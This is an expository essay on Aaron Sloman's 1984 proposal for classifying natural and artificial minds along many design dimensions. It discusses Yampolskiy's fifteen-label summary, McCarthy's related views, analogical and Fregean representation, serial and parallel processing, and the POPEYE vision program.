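# Aaron Sloman's 1984 dimensions for classifying natural and artificial minds

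## The 1984 chapter and its list of differences between minds

Aaron Sloman is a British philosopher who has worked on artificial intelligence since the early 1970s. In a short chapter, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), he considered how to compare the minds of people, animals and machines. He proposed that researchers describe in detail how all the candidates differ, rather than ask which of them have minds. For instance, they may differ in how they store information or in whether they can have wishes about their own wishes.

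The phrase in the chapter's title has become better known than the chapter. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan borrowed it for a talk, *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018). He describes the space as including minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, biological minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of artificial intelligence that could be built. Sloman used a plainer term, "behaving systems", for the things he wanted to compare, which leaves open whether any of them deserves to be called a mind.

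The chapter appeared in *The Mind and the machine*, edited by Steve Torrance (1984), which grew out of presentations at the Second Anglo-French Philosophy Colloquium, held at Middlesex Polytechnic in April 1983. The polytechnic's humanities faculty organised the meeting with the philosophers of the Université de Lille III. Sloman was then at the University of Sussex. Some later accounts place him at Birmingham, which is an easy mistake because he moved there afterwards and online copies of his older papers carry the newer address. The copy of Sloman (1971), *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, for example, lists the School of Social Sciences at Sussex, followed by a note that he is now at Birmingham. Wyatt, Petters and Hogg, in a volume published in his honour, credit him with a large part in shaping both institutions. At Sussex he helped turn a Cognitive Studies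 Programme into a School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences.

### One boundary or many

People arguing about machine minds have mostly assumed that a line divides things with minds from things without them, and have disagreed about where it lies and whether a computer could ever cross it.

Sloman thought this was a bad way to pose the problem. In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) took the endless debates about where to draw such boundaries as a sign that the concepts themselves are confused. He argued that our ordinary concepts of mind are cluster concepts, meaning that each covers a loose bundle of features, none of which settles by itself whether the word applies. Two people can then agree on every fact about an octopus and still disagree about whether it is conscious, because each has picked different features from the bundle. The 1984 proposal makes good sense as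 a response to the same problem, though we should not assume that Sloman already held the whole 2002 theory when he wrote it.

This account of Sloman's proposal relies mainly on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose paper *The Universe of Minds* (2014) opens with a paraphrase of the chapter. According to Yampolskiy, Sloman held that the space of minds contains many discontinuities, so it is neither a continuum from the weakest minds to the greatest nor a dichotomy between things with minds and things without.

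A discontinuity, in this sense, is a difference in design that small changes of degree cannot produce. A thermostat, for example, registers temperature as a single varying quantity. An engineer can make its readings more precise, but it will still have no way to register that the room is cold *because* somebody left the window open. That requires a new kind of mechanism, one that can have an internal state made of related parts.

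A single discontinuity would divide the candidates into two classes, but Sloman describes many, and each divides them differently. A theorem-proving program draws logical inferences but doesn't move around, while a cockroach moves around very well but, as far as anyone knows, proves no theorems. On Sloman's approach, the question of which is closer to having a mind has no answer until somebody says which difference they care about.

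However, the fact that behaving systems differ in many separate ways does not show that all the differences matter equally. Somebody who thinks consciousness is the one difference worth arguing about can accept Sloman's entire classification and still ask where in it consciousness begins. Shanahan does almost exactly this when, straight after praising the phrase, he asks how consciousness is distributed through the space. In the later *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman argues that researchers who discuss consciousness should not restrict themselves to adult humans, and should study and try to model many kinds of minds, asking what each can do and how. This is sensible advice about research, but neither it nor the 1984 chapter proves that the question about consciousness is empty.

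Yampolskiy does not follow Sloman completely. He starts by defining a mind as an "instantiated intelligence" with knowledge of its environment and excludes rocks, which already draws a kind of boundary. Later in the same paper he speculates that consciousness, and maybe free will, are continuous properties that grow with general intelligence, which brings back the sliding scale for at least those two properties.

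Like Sloman, John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted to break the question up. McCarthy (1976), in a December draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, proposed to credit machines with mental qualities one at a time, "instead of bundling them in a concept of mind". He did so because the machines of the time had "rather varied little minds", with only a few mental qualities applying to any of them, and different ones to different machines.

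McCarthy also gave a test for saying that a machine believes or wants something. The statement is *legitimate* when it carries the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. By this test even a thermostat has beliefs. Few machines had beliefs about beliefs, which a program would need to reason about what it did not know and where to find it out. He thought love and hate could be programmed but were unnecessary for intelligent behaviour, while humour and the appreciation of beauty looked much harder to program. He declined in advance to answer anyone who insisted that a machine must also do some further thing before it could be said to have mental qualities, an objection that is another form of the border dispute. He was still working on the theme in July 1983, three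 months after the Middlesex colloquium, when he was drafting *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983) on the question of how much mind machines have.

Sloman knew McCarthy's work. Sloman's 1971 paper discusses a claim by McCarthy and his colleague Patrick Hayes about how philosophy and artificial intelligence bear on each other. The resemblance alone is not enough to establish whether McCarthy's 1976 draft influenced the 1984 chapter, and the two proposals differ. McCarthy kept the everyday vocabulary of belief and desire and asked which words fit which machine. Several of the differences on Sloman's list, such as whether a system works serially or in parallel, have no everyday mental word because they concern how the system is built.

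### Two surveys, of abilities and of designs

Sloman wanted the exploration to proceed at two levels. At the first, which Yampolskiy calls "descriptive", researchers would survey what different minds can do. At the second, they would survey different virtual machines and ask how the machines' properties might explain the findings of the first survey. Yampolskiy calls the second level "exploratory", which may be a slip for "explanatory", since this level is meant to explain the first.

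The first survey covers what a system does internally as well as its outward behaviour. Adding up a bill in one's head counts as doing something, and so does recognising a face across the street and walking on. An inventory of outward movements would miss both, along with much of the list below. For example, an observer can't see a system postpone one of its goals.

The second survey depends on the idea of a virtual machine, which is a machine defined by the operations it performs, whatever hardware carries them out. A spreadsheet is one example. The same spreadsheet can run on a laptop and a phone with different processors because what makes it a spreadsheet is operations such as storing an entry, looking up another cell and recalculating a sum. If the total in the bottom row changes, the useful explanation is that somebody corrected the figure for March and the formula in that row adds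 up the months. A full account of the voltages in the chip would also be true, but it would be immensely long and would differ between the laptop and the phone.

The spreadsheet's architecture consists of its information-processing parts, what each one does, and how they connect. One part stores the entries, another evaluates formulas, a third tracks which cells depend on which others, and a fourth draws the screen. These are parts of the virtual machine and need not be separate pieces of hardware. Someone who knows them can explain and predict what the spreadsheet does.

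Virtual machines mattered to Sloman well before 1984. His book *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (Sloman 1978) was about what computing could teach philosophers, and in a note to the online edition he describes it as mainly concerned with the "biological, psychological and philosophical significance of virtual machinery". He was looking back over several decades and may have sharpened the book's theme, so the note is only moderate evidence of what concerned him most in 1978. But it is consistent with Yampolskiy's account of the role of virtual machines in the chapter.

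Classifying systems by design can reveal differences that a survey of their observed behaviour misses. Two spreadsheet programs might give identical totals for every sheet that a household ever makes, even though one recalculates every cell whenever anything changes and the other recalculates only the cells that depend on the change. Given a sheet with a million formulas, the first may stall while the second carries on. Someone who knew the designs could have predicted this difference, and roughly where it would appear, before anyone observed it.

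McCarthy had reached a similar point from psychology. He observed that mental qualities are awkward to define in terms of behaviour because one quality can keep another from showing. For example, I may think you thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He then imagined a determined behaviourist who tried to understand an electronic computer by defining each of its qualities separately in terms of behaviour, and got nowhere. The investigator could arrive at predictions to compare with experiment only by postulating a whole structure at once, with a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure, and input and output. This is in slight tension with McCarthy's own plan to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. He could reply that qualities can be ascribed separately without being defined separately, which seems right. But it does mean that a list of separate qualities must always be accompanied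 by some account of the underlying structure, which Sloman's second survey would supply.

Sloman later gave a further reason, which concerns people more than machines. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* argues that the human design embodies trade-offs that nobody can understand without looking at alternatives. Forgetting most of the day's details, for example, may look like a defect, but it may also be a drawback that comes with some other benefit. The way to find out is to study or build a system that makes a different trade-off. Sloman therefore saw much overlap between the tasks of scientists and engineers, since both build working systems to test their ideas.

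The method has a limitation that also appears in McCarthy's draft. He wrote that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. Similarly, a survey of designs can be exact about a spreadsheet, because somebody wrote the program, but a researcher studying a crow must infer its architecture from its behavior, and several architectures may fit the same observations. The survey of designs therefore depends on the first survey in the cases where an explanation would be most useful.

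By the time of *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman had expanded the plan, asking researchers to study sets of requirements as well as designs. He called these sets niches, after the niches that animals occupy, and wanted to know which demands different sorts of minds have to meet. The 1984 version, as Yampolskiy reports it, has only the two levels.

### The fifteen divisions

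Sloman's account of the differences between minds is known mostly through a list, which Yampolskiy included in a survey of ways to classify minds. The survey also covers other schemes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, sorts minds by embodiment, according to whether they control one body, several or none. J. Storrs Hall ranks the stages of a developing artificial intelligence against human ability, from well below it to far above. The computer scientist Ivan Havel imagines an "intelligence space" with one axis for every conceivable ability, where a greater distance from the origin means more of that ability. Unlike Havel's axes, many of Sloman's divisions separate different ways of working, such as in discrete steps or continuously, rather than different amounts of something.

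Yampolskiy lists the fifteen labels in a single column and explains none of them. One sentence before the list says that Sloman arrived at them using his virtual machine model. The table sorts the labels into four groups for ease of reference. The plain readings in the right-hand column are reconstructed from the labels, and neither they nor the groups come from Sloman or Yampolskiy.

| Group | Label in Yampolskiy's list | Plain reading (reconstruction) |
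|---|---|---|
| Representation and processing | Quantitative vs structural | Internal states are varying amounts, or are built from related parts |
| | Continuous vs discrete | States shift smoothly, or in separate steps |
| | Complexity of stored instructions | How elaborate a program the system can hold |
| | Serial vs parallel | One operation at a time, or several at once |
| | Distributed vs fundamentally parallel | Uncertain; perhaps linked serial units, or parallel throughout |
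| Contact with the world and reasoning | Connected to external environment vs not connected | Exchanges signals with its surroundings, or is sealed off |
| | Moving vs stationary | Can change its place, or cannot |
| | Capable of modelling others vs not capable | Can represent other agents, or cannot |
| | Capable of logical inference vs not capable | Can derive conclusions from premises, or cannot |
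| Learning and self-monitoring | Fixed vs re-programmable | Keeps the instructions it started with, or can acquire new ones |
| | Self-aware vs not self-aware | Can detect and describe its own internal processes, or cannot |
| Motives and plans | Goal consistency vs goal selection | Uncertain; perhaps goals that never clash, or a choice among goals that do |
| | Meta-motives vs motives | Has motives about its motives, or only ordinary ones |
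| | Able to delay goals vs immediate goal following | Can hold a goal over for later, or acts on it at once |
| | Static plan vs dynamic plan | Carries out a plan as made, or revises it on the way |

The list is Yampolskiy's summary, written thirty years after the chapter. It reduces each difference to a few words, and the number fifteen refers to the entries in his list. His paraphrase is also the source for the statements above about the discontinuities and the two surveys, and for the term "behaving systems", which he puts in quotation marks as Sloman's. The science writer Philip Ball has quoted sentences of the chapter directly, so he is the better source for Sloman's exact words, but none of the fifteen labels comes from him.

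Yampolskiy's labels show small signs of haste. One reads "Statics Plan", and his list of references gives the chapter's title as "The Structure and Space of Possible Minds", although his text has it right. These slips are trivial. The format is a greater reason to doubt the labels, because it presents nearly everything as a choice between two opposites, and the material does not always fit. Complexity of stored instructions has no opposite and is plainly a matter of degree. Motives and meta-motives cannot be true alternatives either, since a meta-motive is a motive about another motive, and a system with meta-motives must also have motives. The real division has to be between systems with only ordinary motives and systems with both kinds.

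Sloman most likely used "self-aware" to mean that a system can monitor its own internal processes, an ability a designer can build in or leave out. A modern reader is likely to take the term to mean "conscious", but a yes-or-no entry for consciousness would bring back the boundary that Sloman wanted to stop arguing about.

Even the general meaning of two pairs is unclear. One contrasts "distributed" with "fundamentally parallel", yet a distributed system, in the usual sense of several processors that share a task, works in parallel. The pair makes sense if it contrasts two kinds of parallel system, a team of serial machines working side by side and a system with no serial machines in it. But then "distributed" is a poor name for the first, since it describes the second at least as well. Sloman may have used both words for the same kind of system, in which case the list wrongly presents parts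 of one description as opposites.

The other odd pair is "goal consistency" against "goal selection". It might separate systems whose goals can never conflict from systems that have to choose between conflicting goals. That would be a sound division, since a thermostat with one setting never has to make such a choice, while a hungry, frightened animal constantly does. Or the two phrases might name different jobs, keeping one's goals consistent and picking the goal to act on now. A single system could do both jobs or neither, so on that reading the list combines two dimensions into one.

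## How a system represents and processes information

Five of the fifteen labels describe what goes on inside a behaving system: whether its internal states are quantities or structures, whether those states change smoothly or in steps, how complex its stored instructions are, whether it works serially or in parallel, and, if parallel, what kind of parallel system it is. Yampolskiy doesn't define these labels, so the definitions have to come from Sloman's other writings or, for subjects he did not discuss, from ordinary computing usage.

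The emphasis on computing fits Sloman's view, as reported in *The Book of Minds* (Ball, 2022), that it was time for discussions of mind to include findings from research on animal cognition, artificial intelligence and computer systems.

### Quantities and structures

A quantitative state is an amount of something, such as a voltage or a thermostat's temperature reading. A structural state has parts that are related to each other, so two structural states can have the same parts arranged differently. A parser, which is a program that works out the grammar of sentences, has structural states.

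A thermostat's sensor measures the temperature of the room as a single value, say 17 degrees. The thermostat repeatedly compares the current value with its setting, say 20, and switches the heating on when the value is lower. It has no other information about the room, and it can do nothing with the value except compare it with another.

Suppose we give a simple parser the sentence "The dog chased the cat". It first labels each word as a determiner, a noun or a verb. Then it looks for sequences that match its rules. One rule combines a determiner and a noun into a noun phrase, which gives "the dog" and "the cat". Another combines a verb and the noun phrase after it into a verb phrase, which gives "chased the cat". The final rule combines the first noun phrase and the verb phrase into a sentence. The result is a tree, with the sentence at the top, the phrases below it and the words at the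 bottom.

Given a tree for "The dog chased the cat", a program can swap the two noun phrases to get "The cat chased the dog", which has the same words but a different meaning. It can find what the dog chased by looking at the noun phrase under the verb. It can also reuse a phrase inside a bigger one, as in "The dog that chased the cat slept", and then do the same to the result, as many times as memory allows.

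A thermostat accurate to a millionth of a degree could do none of this. The extra precision only adds values on the same scale, and a value on a scale has no parts to swap or reuse. Extra sensors don't help much either. Ten sensors give the device a list of ten numbers, each in a place fixed by the wiring, and it still cannot put one reading inside another.

One could object that a structural state, such as the parser's tree, may be only a very precise quantity. The computer stores the tree as a pattern of ones and zeros, and we can read any such pattern as a binary number. Yampolskiy relies on this when he treats every mind as a program and every program as an integer.

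I think the objection fails because the difference lies in what a system's operations do with its states. If we add one degree to the thermostat's reading, it represents a slightly warmer room. If we add one to the number that encodes the tree, we may get a different word, or gibberish. The parser never treats its memory as an amount. Its operations find parts, follow links between them and copy branches, and these operations make the state structural. The division therefore holds between virtual machines, the level at which Sloman wanted explanations, but disappears if we look only at what the memory contains. Likewise, whether an artificial neural network has structural states depends on what its operations do with the long lists of numbers that make up those states.

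### Maps and formulas

Sloman had been arguing about kinds of representation since at least 1971, when he published a paper opposing the view that only logic yields real proofs and that diagrams merely help people find them. He found this view among both analytical philosophers and AI researchers. McCarthy and Hayes, for example, wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. Sloman thought this approach left out much of the reasoning that people and animals do.

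A logical inference is valid if the form of its sentences and the rules for interpreting them make it impossible for the premises all to be true while the conclusion is false. This idea does not require sentences, so Sloman extended it to representations in general. On his definition, representations R₁ to Rₙ entail a further representation R if their structure and the rules for interpreting them make it impossible for R₁ to Rₙ all to represent something that R does not also represent.

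One of Sloman's examples uses circles to stand for groups of people in a room. The first diagram shows the circle for males inside the circle for students, the second shows the circles for students and redheads apart, and the third shows the circles for males and redheads apart. Whether each diagram is accurate depends on who is in the room, but if the first two are accurate, the third must be too. Another example has two levers, each pivoted at its centre, joined by a string that runs round a pulley. An arrow showing how one end moves determines how the far end of the other lever must move. If somebody can't see why, we can draw arrows at the points in between, much as we would fill in the missing lines of a proof.

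Sloman then distinguished two ways a complex representation can work. In an *analogical* representation, the parts and their relations represent parts and relations in the thing represented. A map is the simplest case, because the layout of the dots shows the layout of the towns. The correspondence is more complicated in a drawing of a room, where a mark higher up the page may stand for something higher, further away or nearer, depending on whether it belongs to a wall, the floor or the ceiling.

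In a *Fregean* representation, which Sloman named after the logician Gottlob Frege, the parts combine in basically one way, by applying a function to an argument. Sloman's example is "the brother of the wife of Tom". Applying "the wife of" to Tom gives Tom's wife, and applying "the brother of" to her gives her brother. The phrase contains a sign for Tom, but Tom is not part of the man it refers to. The structure of the phrase matches, if anything, the steps we take to identify him.

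Standard modern logic is purely Fregean, and natural languages are largely so. Sloman did not think that the Fregean and analogical categories covered everything, and he allowed for mixtures. A computer program, for example, is mostly Fregean, but its lines are largely in the order in which the computer executes them, which is an analogical feature.

A Fregean notation can describe politics, music and chemistry with the same few rules, and Sloman thought this generality might account for the extraordinary richness of human thought. But because the notation is not tailored to any subject, its user needs complicated extra methods to solve particular problems efficiently. An analogical representation applies to fewer subjects but can have much of the problem-solving power built in.

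Sloman uses the example of a dog, a fence and some food to show how the form of a representation affects planning. Suppose a planner represents the scene as a drawing. It can draw a straight line from the dog to the food, find that the line crosses the fence, and bend the line sideways until it no longer does. Each small change to the line represents a small change to the route, so the planner can tell which way to keep bending it. If the planner has only a list of sentences about the scene, it can replace one name with another or insert a "not", but such changes have no useful relation to small changes in the route.

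A map is also easier to update than a written list of distances. With 100 towns there are 4,950 pairs, so recording every distance in writing takes 4,950 sentences. If we put one town in the wrong place, we may have to correct 99 of those sentences, whereas on a map we move one dot. Sloman added that many well-formed descriptions, such as "the largest prime number", refer to nothing. Pictures of impossible objects are rarer, so a search through pictures should waste less effort on them.

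Sloman gave representation great weight because the way a system represents a problem helps determine whether the problem is hard, before the system does any reasoning about it. Representation can also produce behaviour that we might otherwise attribute to explicit knowledge. Sloman asked whether dogs *know* that they can't fly over obstacles or push houses out of the way, or simply never consider doing so. He thought a robot could manage without any concept of its own abilities if its procedures for altering its representations produced only changes that it could actually make.

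Most of Sloman's evidence consists of puzzles that people seem to find easy as drawings and hard as equations. These puzzles support the claim that the format of a problem matters, but they give weaker support to his further conjecture that much intelligent behaviour in people and animals uses map-like representations inside the head. Sloman conceded that he had said nothing about how to program any of this, and in a later headnote he wrote that he had acquired "a keener appreciation of the gap" between formulating such ideas and building them into a computing system. He also noticed that a Fregean system can gain the same advantage as a picture. If it stores the names of some objects in order of size and tries them in that order, its search moves steadily from small to large, as it would in a picture. The contrast therefore depends on procedures as well as symbols, as it did with the parser.

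Chapter 7 of Sloman's *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), "Intuition and analogical reasoning", is a shortened version of the paper. In notes he added to the online edition decades later, Sloman connected it with the book's chapter on vision, whose examples involve several internal "languages" used at once. He wrote that each language builds wholes out of parts, but the parts need not form a line, as words do, or even be separate.

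Strangely, Yampolskiy's fifteen labels don't include the contrast between analogical and Fregean representation. "Quantitative vs structural" is a different distinction, because maps and formulas both have parts that relate to each other, so both count as structural. A reader who took "structural" to mean "like a language" would wrongly classify maps as quantitative and miss the point Sloman had spent the 1970s making.

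### Smooth change and separate steps

A continuous system can pass through every value between two states, as mercury does in a thermometer, whereas a discrete system jumps from state to state, as an abacus does when somebody moves a bead.

Both quantities and structures can vary continuously or discretely, although the two distinctions are easy to confuse. The thermometer's state is a quantity that varies continuously, while a turnstile's count is a quantity that goes up in steps of one. The parser's structures are discrete, since there is no tree halfway between "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". A working model of Sloman's levers is a continuous structure, because the levers can tilt to any angle while the parts and their connections stay the same.

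In 1971 Sloman also criticised McCarthy and Hayes for representing the world as a system of finite automata, which are simple machines that are always in one of a limited number of separate states. He thought that other representations were better suited to an environment in which sizes, positions, speeds and temperatures vary along ordered and often continuous dimensions. AI researchers had concentrated on tasks such as chess and searching for proofs, where the possibilities have no obvious order. When a plank slides across a ditch, its possible positions do have an order, and Sloman regarded the ability to think about such changes as a minimal requirement for coping with our surroundings. He suggested that it might be unwise to start with harder tasks such as chess and proofs.

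However, a digital computer can slide a simulated plank a thousandth of a millimetre at a time. That is probably good enough for Sloman's purposes in 1971, since he asked for "relatively smoothly ordered sequences of states", and very small steps in the right order provide them. This division looks much less like a discontinuity than the previous one, because greater precision can turn a crude discrete system into a good approximation of a continuous one but cannot turn a thermostat into a parser. The approximation can still fail where tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather.

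### The complexity of stored instructions

Some sets of stored instructions are easy to rank by complexity. A music box stores its tune as pins on a cylinder and plays the notes in order, whatever happens around it. A washing machine's program is more complex because it contains conditions, such as waiting until the drum is full before turning it. A parser's instructions are more complex still, because its rules apply to the results of other rules.

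It is harder to say what to measure, because a program's length is not an adequate guide. Suppose a program answers questions by looking each one up in a table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, strings of ten words. Even if only a minute fraction of them make sense, the table will be far longer than any parser, yet the program only finds an entry and prints what is next to it. The parser may have only a few dozen rules, but it can handle sentences that nobody listed.

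Sloman also used the lookup table in a 1985 conference paper on the philosopher John Searle's views on machines and mentality. He argued that we can't rely on such a table to cope with the unanticipated, and that the same is true to a lesser degree of less rigid programs. If a machine performs like a human in a finite set of tests, we can't assume that it would do so in other situations. Judging a machine purely by its behaviour, as in Turing's test, is therefore risky, and Sloman concluded that we have to look at its design. The paper came out a year after the chapter, so it is reasonable evidence of why he would want a dimension about stored instructions.

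Yampolskiy proposes measuring whole mind designs by their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. This works well for some lookup tables, because even a large table scores low if a short rule can generate all its entries. But a string of random digits scores about as high as any string of that length can, even if it does nothing useful. Yampolskiy also acknowledges that there is no general method for calculating the score.

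A universal Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that can carry out any program written on its tape. Yampolskiy cites one that needs only 22 built-in instructions. It is hard to classify as simple or complex, because those instructions are about as simple as they could be, while the program on the tape can be as elaborate as we like. The word "stored" suggests that Sloman meant the program. If so, installing new software can quickly move a system a long way along this dimension.

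### One thing at a time, or many at once

A system can process information serially, performing one operation at a time, or in parallel, performing several at once. A chess program on a single processor examines positions one after another, while the light-sensitive cells in an eye all respond to a scene together.

Some jobs that look serial can be done largely in parallel. When we add two long numbers by hand, we work from right to left because each column may need a carry from the column before. With 64 binary digits, a carry might have to pass through all 64 columns. But a circuit can determine for all the columns at once, before any carry arrives, whether each will create a carry, pass one on or absorb it. It can then combine the results from neighbouring columns in pairs, then in fours, and so on, which settles every carry after about six rounds. The time then grows with the logarithm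 of the number of digits rather than in proportion to it.

The standard objection to treating the division between serial and parallel systems as deeply important is that a serial computer can simulate a parallel one. Suppose a parallel machine has 1,000 components and runs for 50 steps. A serial machine can compute the first step for each component in turn, store the results, and then move on to the second step. It will reach exactly the same answer after about 50,000 operations, plus some bookkeeping. If it is also 1,000 times faster, it will finish at about the same time. The two therefore seem to differ only in speed, which is a matter of degree.

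Sloman's work on virtual machines supplies a reply, although nothing in Yampolskiy's account shows that Sloman gave it in 1984. The simulated machine has 1,000 components active in the same simulated moment, while the hardware running it has one processor doing one thing at a time. Both descriptions are true, but they describe different machines. If the simulated machine is the one that explains what the system does, the system counts as parallel in the classification. The simulation proves that serial hardware can support a parallel design, but not that parallel and serial designs are the same.

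The difference between serial and parallel processing matters when a system has to act while its surroundings change. For example, a robot might walk at one metre per second and plan its route as it goes. In a serial design, it alternates between planning and looking, so if planning takes four seconds, it walks four metres without looking. In a parallel design, a separate process watches the path all the time and can interrupt the planner when a child runs out.

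A programmer can get the second design to run on a single processor by switching between the two processes many times a second. But she has to add three things the first robot lacks: a mechanism that does the switching, rules about which process may interrupt the other, and somewhere to keep a half-finished plan. A faster planner would shorten the first robot's blind spells, perhaps until they no longer mattered, so timing alone is a matter of degree. The ability to interrupt planning is a better argument for Sloman, because some planning problems have no reliable upper limit on how long they take, and a robot that can't stop partway will sometimes get stuck however fast it is.

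Controlling several actions at once raises a similar difficulty. When a robot reaches for a cup, one process moves the arm while another keeps the body balanced, and each changes what the other has to do. If the reach finishes before the balancing begins, the robot falls over. A serial processor can manage both only if the program divides them into small steps and synchronizes them, which amounts to implementing the parallel design in software.

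Sloman's other work suggests he would have cared about these cases. In a later essay on the architecture of minds, he describes partly independent processes that run concurrently and on different time scales. He adds that a set of requirements will not in general have a unique design solution, so he would not have been surprised by two robots that did the same job in different ways.

The objection still has some force, because a serial machine with enough time and memory can compute anything that an ordinary digital parallel machine can. The distinction between serial and parallel is therefore less stark than the one between the thermostat and the parser. We also have to specify which virtual machine we are describing as serial or parallel, since a neural network simulated on a single processor is parallel at one level and serial at the level below.

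"Distributed vs fundamentally parallel" makes most sense as a contrast between a team of serial machines and a system that contains none. The computers in a bank's branches are such a team, since each keeps its own accounts and sends the others its totals. The retina is fundamentally parallel. We can explain the bank's system by following one computer at a time and then looking at the messages between them. We would learn very little about the retina that way, because a single cell's response means almost nothing until we know what its neighbours are doing. "Fundamentally" might instead distinguish parallel hardware from simulated parallelism, but then "distributed" would be a very odd name for the simulated kind.

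## Perception, movement, inference and models of other agents

Four more of Yampolskiy's labels describe whether a behaving system is connected to an external environment, whether it moves, and whether it can make logical inferences or model other agents. Parsing doesn't require the first of these, since a parser can build a tree for "The dog chased the cat" without any means of detecting dogs or cats.

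Sloman's work on vision in the 1970s shows that a system needs much more than a plug-in connection before it can use a camera, so the word "connected" makes the task sound simpler than it is.

### Perception as interpretation

Sloman devoted chapter 9 of *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* to perception. He agreed with Immanuel Kant that perceiving is an active process, in which we use what we already know to interpret what our senses receive. His main example is a picture of scattered dots. Most people who know English soon see a jumble of capital letters in it and read the word EXIT. But if they look at the picture through a hole about three millimetres wide, they see only a few dots at a time, which could be part of almost anything.

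We need to know which dots belong together to work out what they depict, but knowing what they depict helps us group them. Sloman thought a perceiver could escape this circle by starting with the few fragments that are fairly clear and using them to interpret their neighbours.

An earlier program by David Waltz had done something similar with line drawings of blocks. Each junction between lines had several possible interpretations, and the program discarded any that were inconsistent with every remaining interpretation of a neighbouring junction. According to Sloman, it did surprisingly well, but it needed perfectly connected lines. He wanted a program that could cope with gaps and clutter.

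### How POPEYE read a word

The program was POPEYE, which Sloman developed at Sussex with David Owen, Geoffrey Hinton and Frank O'Gorman. Its input was a rectangular grid in which every cell was either black or white. The researchers could make a picture harder by adding stray dots or deleting real ones. To find the letters, POPEYE had to relate six kinds of structure:

1. dots and gaps in the grid
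2. straight lines on a flat surface
3. flat plates made of rectangular bars, which can overlap and hide parts of one another
4. the strokes that make up letters
5. sequences of letters
6. words

Structures at one level represent structures at the next. A row of dots can represent a line, two parallel lines can represent the edges of a bar, and a bar can represent a stroke of a letter. The rules often allow more than one interpretation. Two lines that meet in an L may show the corner of one bar or the place where two bars join, and the vision program POPEYE had to use the surroundings to choose between them.

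The program first sampled parts of the picture until it found fragments that clearly suggested lines. It compared these lines, picked those with the strongest support, and searched near them for evidence of bars. A few dots running parallel to a strong line might be the other edge of a bar, although on their own they would have meant very little. A cluster of bars could then suggest a letter, which the program would use to interpret more of the unclear fragments nearby.

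The higher levels also guided the lower ones. Suppose POPEYE had found an E, an X and a T, with something unclear between the X and the T. From its knowledge of words, it could guess that the unclear letter was an I. An I would have an upright bar with edges in particular places, so the program could work out which dots to group together, and might even conclude that some were missing from the picture.

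POPEYE worked at several levels at once. In notes from 2001, Sloman contrasted this with other programs of the 1970s, in which only one part was active at a time and handed over control only when it needed information from another part. If the active part was following a dead end and didn't detect this, it could stay stuck forever. In POPEYE, a result from one level could interrupt work at another level that had not requested it. For instance, the search for lines could stop once there was enough evidence for the word EXIT.

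Stopping perceptual processing early saves time, which an animal may need to escape a predator, but it causes mistakes. POPEYE sometimes identified the wrong word when further processing would have revealed the error. Sloman compared this with greeting somebody we think we know and realising, after they have gone, that it was someone else. He considered such shortcuts rational in what he called a "cognitively friendly" world, where things fall into familiar kinds and a few clues usually identify them.

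POPEYE is reasonable evidence that this method can work on a small problem, but much weaker evidence about how people see. Sloman said it would be "very rash" to treat the program as an explanation of human abilities. Its world had no curves, real depth or movement. Sloman, Owen and colleagues gave further details in a 1978 conference paper, *Representation and Control in Vision*, but the team never published a full description and failed to get a grant to extend the project.

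Sloman partly blamed the influence of the vision researcher David Marr. Marr argued that artificial pictures had misled people into building such elaborate systems, since natural images contain far more information and a program that used it would need less guidance from higher levels. Sloman replied that a theory of vision also has to explain how people read cartoons and dotted words so easily, and that mist and dirty windows degrade natural images. His reply seems right, but it shows only that we sometimes need guidance from higher levels. Ordinary seeing in good light might depend on it much less than POPEYE did.

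### What a connection to the environment adds

POPEYE had some of the machinery of perception but was hardly connected to an environment. Its pictures came from other programs or from a graphics terminal, and it couldn't act on anything. A robot that used similar machinery in a kitchen would face several further problems.

Timing matters in perception because the scene can change while the computer is still processing the image. Sloman recalled how slow the computers of the 1970s were, giving 20 minutes as an example of the time needed just to find the edges in an image of a cup and saucer. A theorem prover that finished 20 minutes late would still have a correct proof, but by the time a robot found the cup, somebody could have moved it to the sink.

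The robot's information can also be wrong or go out of date. Its belief that the cup is on the table depends on a fallible interpretation of an image and may stop being true a second later, whereas a theorem prover can keep relying on its axioms because they don't change. The robot therefore needs to track how well supported its beliefs are and decide when to look again.

Finally, the robot has to respond to events it wasn't looking for, such as a pan boiling over while it searches for a spoon. POPEYE already allowed one internal process to interrupt another, but with a live camera, events outside the system can also trigger interruptions. Like the walking robot, the kitchen robot needs a process that continuously monitors sensory input.

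A theorem prover without sensors needs none of this, but it still counts as a behaving system because searching for a proof is a behavior. Excluding it would make sensors a requirement for having a mind. Yampolskiy comes close to requiring this when he limits his own analysis to minds that can actively interact with their environment and with other minds, but his list of Sloman's dimensions allows for systems that are not connected.

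The division between connected and unconnected systems makes more sense if it concerns exchanges that take place while the system is working. Otherwise, one could object that no useful program is really unconnected, since somebody has to type in the axioms and read the proof. That person could leave while the program runs without affecting the proof. On this reading, the environment doesn't have to be physical. Yampolskiy allows that a mind could control an avatar in a virtual world and react to simulated sensations. If that world kept changing, the program would face the same problems of timing, uncertainty and interruption as the robot in the kitchen.

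### Moving and staying put

The division between moving and stationary systems is cruder. A train travels but only follows its rails, while a robot arm bolted to a factory floor may have a camera and a program for picking up awkwardly placed parts. For comparing minds, whether a system guides its own movements presumably matters more than whether it changes its place.

Guided movement makes perception harder in one respect. When a robot turns its camera to the left, everything in the image shifts to the right, much as it would if the room had moved. The robot can tell the difference by using its motor command to predict how the image should change, and attributing only the remaining changes to the room. But movement also provides information, because a robot that can't tell whether it is looking at one object or two can move sideways and look again.

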